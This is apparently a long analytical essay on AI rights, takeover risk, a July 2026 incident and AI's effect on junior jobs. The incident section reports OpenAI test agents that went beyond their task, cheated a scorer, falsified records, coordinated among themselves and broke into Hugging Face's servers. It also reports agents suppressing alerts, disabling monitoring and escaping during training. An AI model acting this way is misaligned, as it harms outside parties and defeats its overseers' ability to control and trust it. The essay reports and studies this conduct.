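Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably keep the peace either, though it could in some cases. Suppose the right shifts 1,500 of the payoff from people to the AI when people exploit it and it obeys. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by attacking. People get 3,500, still more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The result is an unpleasant peace in which people exploit the AI and it obeys.

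But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave people with less than 2,999, so they would no longer benefit from exploiting it. People also lose something for as long as they respect this kind of right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

### What contracts would change

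Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as companies can. The contracts they have in mind are ordinary deals. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, and sue if it didn't get the time. They don't imagine a contract in which both sides promise not to attack, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

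In their model, each side gains only 3 from a deal, but the two sides can keep making deals as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

| After rights | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Neither side now gains by attacking a partner who is willing to trade. This also partly answers Dennett's question about the robot that signs a contract, because a machine with property and future income has something to lose even if it can't die.

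Salib and Goldstein support the model with evidence about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but the people studied had similar needs and couldn't copy themselves.

### How secure would the peace be?

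Salib and Goldstein write that contracts would make cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best one whatever the other side does, but their payoff table doesn't support this. An AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Mutual attack is therefore still stable, and peace depends on how far each side trusts the other.

The trust needed for trade depends on how much trade is worth. Suppose each side decides once, at the start, whether to trade or attack, and a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000. If *p* is the chance the other side will trade, then trading is worth 6,000*p* and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so trading is better only if *p* is above 50%. If trade is worth just 5,001, *p* has to be above 99.9%, but if it is worth 14,000, *p* only has to be above 10%. Rights can help by making trade more valuable,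 and so can a well-known law, by giving each side reason to expect the other to keep to it.

The model also leaves out the fact that a gain in the distant future is usually worth less than one today. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only if the value of future deals falls very slowly. If each deal is worth 99.9% as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, and attacking is worth more however long trade might last. For trade to be better with these payoffs, the value must fall by less than 0.06% per deal. A small chance after each deal that trade will stop for good has the same effect. The numbers are only illustrative, but each deal does have to be worth a fair amount compared with what a victor could seize.

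Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that people could sell their work even to an AI that does it better. Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour but charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Alice is faster. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so it could use all its chips for mathematics.

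This arrangement works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to live. If it is short of energy, every person uses energy that it could use instead. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", and that a system sure of defeating humanity might have no need to trade. Trade could even help an AI reach that point by letting it accumulate resources.

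For this reason they would deny AI systems some rights that people have, including the rights to improve themselves, to reproduce and to keep their activities private. Deutsch would probably call a ban on self-improvement a shackle. The two proposals disagree about how much power the machines should have, which is the issue that matters most if some of them turn out to be hostile.

Treating humanity as one player also hides a practical problem. The company that paid to build an AI would lose control of its property and earnings, while everyone would share in the extra safety. Companies would have good reason to oppose the change, even if it made people as a whole better off.

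### Hinton's beings

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks machines with minds already exist. "I believe they're already conscious," he told Big Technology. According to its summary of the interview, he also thinks they understand us. He points out that chatbots sometimes play dumb in tests or ask whether someone is testing them. Researchers then describe the chatbot as "aware" of the test, which he says means conscious in everyday speech.

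This argument relies on two meanings of "aware". A model may represent the situation as a test and act on that without experiencing anything. As Lichtenberg reports, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of beings, not beings themselves. Even if Marcus is right, a model that hides its abilities during a test is a problem for the people testing it.

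Hinton expects AI to become much more intelligent than people. According to Fortune, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, called this a "wild guess", and compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub. Lichtenberg gives the same figures for human extinction within 30 years, which is a different outcome, since people might survive a takeover. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes his challenge to name one case of a dumber thing controlling a smarter one.

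A crying baby who gets its mother out of bed comes close to being such a case, and Hinton's remedy is modelled on that relationship. In August 2025 he urged companies to give AI "maternal instincts", and he returned to the idea that December in Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. At a conference in New York in May 2026 he said that we should make AI systems "beings that care about us". He compared choosing their training data to choosing what a child reads, and said that nobody would teach a child to read from serial killers' diaries.

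Lichtenberg suggests that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about AI being a new kind of being. But a machine doesn't need real motives to be dangerous, so the warning of a takeover doesn't depend on consciousness. Whether a machine could care about people as a mother does, or only act reliably in their interests, does depend on consciousness, and so does whether people would owe the machine anything in return.

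Deutsch might object that a machine that couldn't help caring about people would be no freer than one that couldn't help playing chess. But parents don't choose to love their children either, and few people would call them slaves for it. He would have to explain why designed affection is worse than evolved affection.

A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to pay for the research. Hinton compares the AI industry to the bands of apes from which people descend, whose rivalry favoured loyalty within the group and cruelty to outsiders. Companies now compete to make the most capable AI, and he doesn't expect this competition to produce machines that are kind to us. He says it isn't too late to make machines that care, but that "nobody's putting much effort into that".

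## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: what followed when agents exceeded their task

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and summarised them in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, published their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

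### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions ruled out any other method. The agents were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

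Many of the tasks had no solution. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

Agents had been leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service since May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. Late on 8 July an agent started a new message board, where it asked for help with a task it had judged impossible. Within hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

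The agents' messages were mostly questions and requests at first, and later mostly ways to cheat. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others announced "holds" and "vetoes" to keep agents from spoiling each other's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

On 10 July an agent posted working login credentials for Hugging Face, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. They ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine, and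 Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network. A security alert there on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the cause, which it made public two days later.

### Trying to fool a check that didn't exist

Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But they had read in a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. Instead they spent days looking for a way to make their solutions seem legitimate. OpenAI concludes that they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

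Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The primary motive seemed to be learning about the scorer for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's summary emphasizes looking up solutions more. The two motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

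These figures are rough. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. They also warn that they can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deceived them, since copies of it had taken part in the attack. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them computing credits worth roughly $400,000 and could remove non-public information from their report.

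### Goals or training?

Both reports describe the agents as believing and wanting things. A reader who objects to this language can treat it as Dennett's intentional stance and ask how well it predicts the agents' behavior.

Predicting the agents' actions from their beliefs works best where those beliefs were mistaken. The agents wrongly expected a check on their methods, so they investigated the scorer and tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Anyone who knew only how OpenAI scored the test would have expected an agent with the right flag to submit it and stop. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, though all the ones that the investigators found were small tests. A model's written reasoning may not match what drives it, but here the agents' actions fit what they wrote.

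A wish to pass the test explains less well why agents helped one another even when doing so could hurt their own chances. We would expect an agent that cared only about its own result to use what others posted and contribute little. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding, and some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts. A further goal of helping the group would account for this, but if every surprising action is a reason to add another goal, the explanation can fit any behavior and so can't be used to predict what agents will do.

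Training is a separate reason to expect such cooperation. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on a shared task, and believes this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. It also found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced them.

The two explanations are compatible. Training explains why the agents tended to cheat, persist and cooperate, and their beliefs and goals explain why those tendencies led them to Hugging Face. METR wants investigators to ask both what "motives" drove an agent's misconduct and how training and deployment produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

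### Competing with people over a test score

The agents competed with people through conflict, because they pursued an aim at Hugging Face's expense and tried to get past its defences. Like the birdsong program, they were working on an assigned task, but they were also working against the people who had assigned it. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit particular weaknesses, and an agent that passed by deception would have given it a false answer. Some agents drifted away from the task altogether, and one wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

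The agents showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One agent had the access to delete or restart the company's machines but decided that using it would be too great an ethical risk, though it carried on with the rest of the attack.

The agents did not misunderstand their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is strong evidence against Melanie Mitchell's suggestion that a machine would be safe if it truly understood what people meant, at least if understanding means using information appropriately. In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered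 alerting a human, and none did so.

The attack partly fits Bostrom's and Russell's predictions about instrumental goals. The agents gathered credentials and access to computers, which are useful for almost any task. But the predictions also say that capable systems will try to keep themselves running, and some of these agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs. Several believed they could no longer pass, so they had little reason to protect themselves.

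### What Searle, List and Keshet could say

Searle could accept every event in the two reports and still deny that the agents literally believed anything about a scorer. He would compare their remarks about ethics to the Chinese answers that come out of his room. The attack killed nobody, so it doesn't refute his claim that computers won't rise up and kill us by themselves. But it weakens his reason for that claim, which was that a machine without real motives won't set out to do harm unless someone programs it with malicious intent. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. If Searle is right that machines lack real motives, the agents that attacked the company had no malice either.

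List would ask whether the agents' behaviour is best explained by treating them as choosing, and he has more evidence here than with the chess program. One agent planned an experiment on the scorer, then cancelled it. It had estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of making its own task fail. Agents in similar situations also acted differently from one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. A few others refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't."

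List's condition of causal control is harder to check. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, apparently taking this as permission. The message seems to have changed the first agent's decision, but confirming that would require rerunning the episode without it. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into other systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Such a large change makes it doubtful that the model has one stable set of goals. List can accept all of this and still leave open whether the agents had free will.

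The hardest case for Keshet, who denies that models can make commitments of their own, is an agent that had agreed to a risky experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word. The first agent wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go", and it apparently went through with the experiment. This resembles being bound by a promise, which nothing in Voyager did. Keshet can accept that the agent wrote these words and that the promise affected what it did, but deny that it regarded the promise as its own. His view would then depend on what happens inside the agent, and no record of promises kept or broken could count against that view.

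### The case for calling it an accident

Human decisions explain much of what happened. OpenAI told its agents to attack software, gave many of them impossible tasks, and let some run for days, all without the safeguards it uses in its public products. It also had a system for monitoring what agents write as they reason, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that staff missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On this reading, the agents were dangerous test equipment that their operators failed to contain.

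Poor containment explains why the attack was possible, and it is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot would do the same in ordinary use. But it doesn't explain what the agents did once they had internet access. They went to a company that they thought might have information about the test, when they could have done nothing or caused damage at random. To predict that, OpenAI's staff would have had to ask what the agents were trying to achieve, which people don't need to ask about most equipment.

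### Who is responsible

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. It said the incident "should never have occurred" and listed its own failings, including training that had reinforced cheating, gaps in monitoring and a slow response to early signs. Wijk and colleagues didn't assign blame, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. But they found that agents had looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible.

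California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, holds OpenAI responsible for the attack. On 16 November 2026 he sued the company for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay penalties.

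He argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack because it knew that its models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". This argument depends on predicting the agents' behaviour from what they were trying to do, which is the sort of explanation he seems to reject. But as with the birdsong program, he can consistently explain behaviour this way and still blame only the people in charge.

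Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although it had made only 27 cases public. As International Business Times UK points out, this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. In one case, on 20 September, an agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but training continued for another two hours.

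An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites two of the company's more recent findings. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. If that is generally true, a court order to supervise agents closely would become harder to carry out as the models improve.

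## Entry-level jobs: does AI compete with workers?

Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a translation program doesn't work against people, but a translator can still lose her job to it. Economists judge this kind of competition by how a machine changes the demand for someone's work. The program is a tool that complements the translator's labour if it makes an hour of her work worth more to an employer, and a competitor that substitutes for her labour if it does the work in her place.

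### A tool for one translator and a competitor for another

Suppose an agency translates instruction manuals. For each manual, a junior translator spends six hours on a draft and a senior translator spends four hours checking it. The agency then buys an AI system that writes the draft, so the junior needs only an hour to prepare the text and tidy up the result. Each manual now takes five hours of work instead of ten. The agency lowers its price and customers order more.

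| | Manuals a month | Junior hours | Senior hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| After, if orders grow a little | 120 | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| After, if orders grow a lot | 250 | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 |

When the hours needed per manual are halved, total hours rise only if orders more than double. The elasticity of demand, *ε*, measures how strongly customers respond to price. If the price falls in proportion to the hours per manual, *h*, and *ε* is constant, total hours are proportional to *h*^(1−*ε*). Halving *h* then multiplies total hours by 0.71 if *ε* is 0.5, and by 1.41 if *ε* is 1.5.

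The system is a tool for the agency's seniors, but it competes with the juniors. With 250 orders, the agency employs more people than before, yet juniors have lost more than half their hours. They would get all those hours back only if orders reached 600.

AI could be a good tool for every junior who has a job and still reduce the number of junior jobs. Rost and Stephany (2026) point out in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* that if AI helps inexperienced workers most, a firm may need fewer of them for the same output.

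### Why a better machine need not take all the work

People could have work even if a machine were better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who pays an accountant to do her tax return, although she could do it faster herself, because she earns more by spending that time on legal work. David Ricardo made the underlying argument about trade between countries in 1817.

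Suppose an AI system can do 30 patent searches or translate 6 pages in an hour of computing time, while a person can do 1 search or translate 3 pages in an hour. The AI is faster at both, but in the time it takes to translate a page, it could have done five searches. A person could have done only a third of a search in the time they take to translate a page. People therefore have a comparative advantage in translation, and while computing time is scarce, it makes sense to use all of it for searches and leave the translating to people.

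Their wages depend on what computing time costs. If a search is worth $2, an hour of computing brings in $60, so nobody will use it for translation unless the six pages it can translate in that hour also bring in $60, or $10 each. A person who translates three pages an hour can then charge up to $30 an hour. If companies build so many data centres that an hour of computing costs $4, six pages also cost $4, and the translator can't charge more than $2 an hour. She still has the same comparative advantage, but it is worth 93% less to her. Her wage could also collapse if the AI got better at translating. If it could translate 60 pages an hour and computing still cost $60 an hour, she could charge at most $3 an hour.

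Things that AI makes would probably become cheaper too, so her $2 would buy more of them. That wouldn't help with the rent if land stayed scarce, or with the electricity bill if data centres were bidding for the same power. If the wage is too low to live on, or below the legal minimum, she won't have the job. Comparative advantage ensures that there is some work people give up less to do than AI would, but not that it pays enough to live on.

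### Young workers in exposed occupations

Irene Chang graduated in engineering from Georgia Tech in May 2026. According to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), she had applied for about 450 jobs by August and had 19 interviews but no offers, and she thinks AI may be part of the reason. Neither she nor the employers can observe what would have happened without AI, so economists compare groups of workers that AI should affect differently.

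Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) used payroll records from ADP. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US employees a month, at firms that appear in the records throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, and compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

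Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. The gap among young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

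Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined whether employment changed differently where AI did people's work than where it helped them do it. They used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. In occupations where a larger share of requests were for Claude to do the task, young people's employment had fallen more, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation in that share (a measure of how much occupations typically differ). Requests for help showed no such pattern among young people. This is what one would expect if AI competes with junior workers as it does at the translation agency, though the records cover how people use one chatbot, not what employers decided.

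The economists say they haven't estimated the effect of AI. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, so some of the later fall reversed that boom. For young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and then lost about 30, of which the boom can explain 13. The effect of education is harder to interpret. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated fall shrank from 18 points to 9. Something else might be hurting graduates, or AI might be replacing the kind of knowledge people acquire at university.

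It is also unclear how far the result applies outside ADP's customers, who tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Government records give the payroll result some support. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, finds that early-career employment fell by 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because firms hired fewer people. But hiring fell immediately, which is surprising if AI was the cause, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within weeks.

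### Remote work as a rival explanation

Software developers can use AI for much of their work and can also do it from home, while electricians can do neither. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work. A study that considers only AI may therefore attribute effects of remote work to AI. Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring, because it makes new employees harder to supervise and slows their learning.

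Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analyzed AI and remote work separately, much higher exposure to either one (by two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank and was often indistinguishable from zero.

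They also found that, among firms with a similar mix of occupations, those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. This is better evidence than exposure alone because it concerns what firms did. But firms that offer remote work may also differ in other ways, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that such firms were later more likely to adopt AI.

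Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their own data and found that it accounted for little. The gap among young workers appeared even in occupations that people can't do from home, including some that are highly exposed to AI, such as bank teller and receptionist. Allowing for remote work reduced the estimated fall only from 18 points to 15. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, exposure to AI still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted employees by age from payrolls, while Lambert and Schindler judged seniority from job titles and online career histories.

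The timing suggests that remote work explains at least the start of the decline better than AI does. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. He also suggests that the two causes are connected, because the pandemic put routine office tasks into a form that machines could read. A junior who receives and returns her work as files is easier to replace with software than one who learns by sitting next to a colleague. If Deming is right, there may be no clear way to separate AI's effect on hiring from that of remote work.

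### The graduates of 2026 and the newest figures

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, expected any effect to be easiest to see in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work and more firms were using AI than before. They used the US government's monthly household survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. Because graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, they compared that summer with earlier summers. They also compared the graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree.

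They found no spike in unemployment and no significant rise relative to either group. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more common.

This finding is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who can't find work as an analyst and takes a job in a café reduces employment in the exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. This kind of survey also includes fairly few recent graduates, so it could miss a moderate effect. The finding is still evidence against claims that AI had already caused mass unemployment among recent graduates.

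Figures from Europe are just as mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) describes an indicator for 140 occupations that Germany's ifo Institute published on 9 November. In the occupations most exposed to AI, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment had risen by 1.8%. The institute's researchers warn that smaller age groups and longer periods of study may have contributed to the fall.

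Eurofound, an EU agency, had reached a different conclusion in September. Across the EU, the rate at which young people started new jobs fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, but the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a slightly larger proportional drop. In occupations that use AI heavily, the slowdown was similar for both age groups. However, Eurofound counted everyone aged 15 to 29 as young, so a decline among those looking for their first professional job could be missing from its figures.

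### Does it matter whether the machine understands?

Functional understanding matters to an employer who replaces a translator with AI, because it affects whether the translations are good enough. If AI lacks it, that should protect jobs that involve unusual cases. For example, if a manual's text has a valve turning left but the diagram shows it turning right, a good translator will ask the manufacturer which is correct. In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany tested whether managers see such a limit by asking managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They randomly described the work as either standardised or requiring judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. Managers who read the second description were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee.

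Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the kind of work must have caused the difference in the answers. But the managers were only saying what they would do, and nobody asked them whether they thought AI lacked understanding. The payroll data show a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from books, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge. Neither finding shows a permanent limit on AI, since a system that became better at unusual cases could compete for that work too.

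Accountability also protects jobs. A court may accept a translation only if a qualified person certifies it, and that rule would keep someone employed even if AI never made a mistake. The managers in the experiment considered human oversight more important for the complex work, though only by 0.15 points. But one person might certify what twenty people used to translate, so a need for oversight doesn't protect many jobs by itself. Trust doesn't either. Some customers will pay extra to deal with a person, but the German experiment can't show how many.

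The people who check AI's drafts have to learn how to do it. Rost and Stephany ask where firms will get the experienced workers they still want if AI writes all the drafts. The agency saves money by not hiring juniors, but in ten years it may find that it has nobody experienced enough to notice the valve.

### Staying in control or becoming unnecessary

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that much human work will come to consist of checking machines. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, since organisations, laws and habits change slowly even if the models improve quickly. They think people will stay in control by specifying tasks, monitoring systems and limiting what they can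 do, and that businesses will want this because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles one by one, each replacement can make sense to whoever decides on it, while people as a whole lose their influence over institutions. This doesn't require AI to intend it, or to have any aims, because a company that kept more people than it needed would lose business to one that didn't.

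The employment figures so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast better. Change has been gradual, firms have mostly slowed hiring instead of dismissing people, and total employment has grown. But Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens once AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people, and figures from 2026 can't show whether that will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also depends on people being able to control AI. That becomes harder if nobody trains people to check its work, or if, as Dennett warned, people lose the skills they hand over to machines.

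Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest in assuming that people's influence depends so heavily on being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments are very careful not to offend them, because they vote and own property. People replaced by AI could vote for a share of what it produced. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners depend on a state that still needs workers, who support pensions because they expect to receive them later. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself without workers or pensioners.
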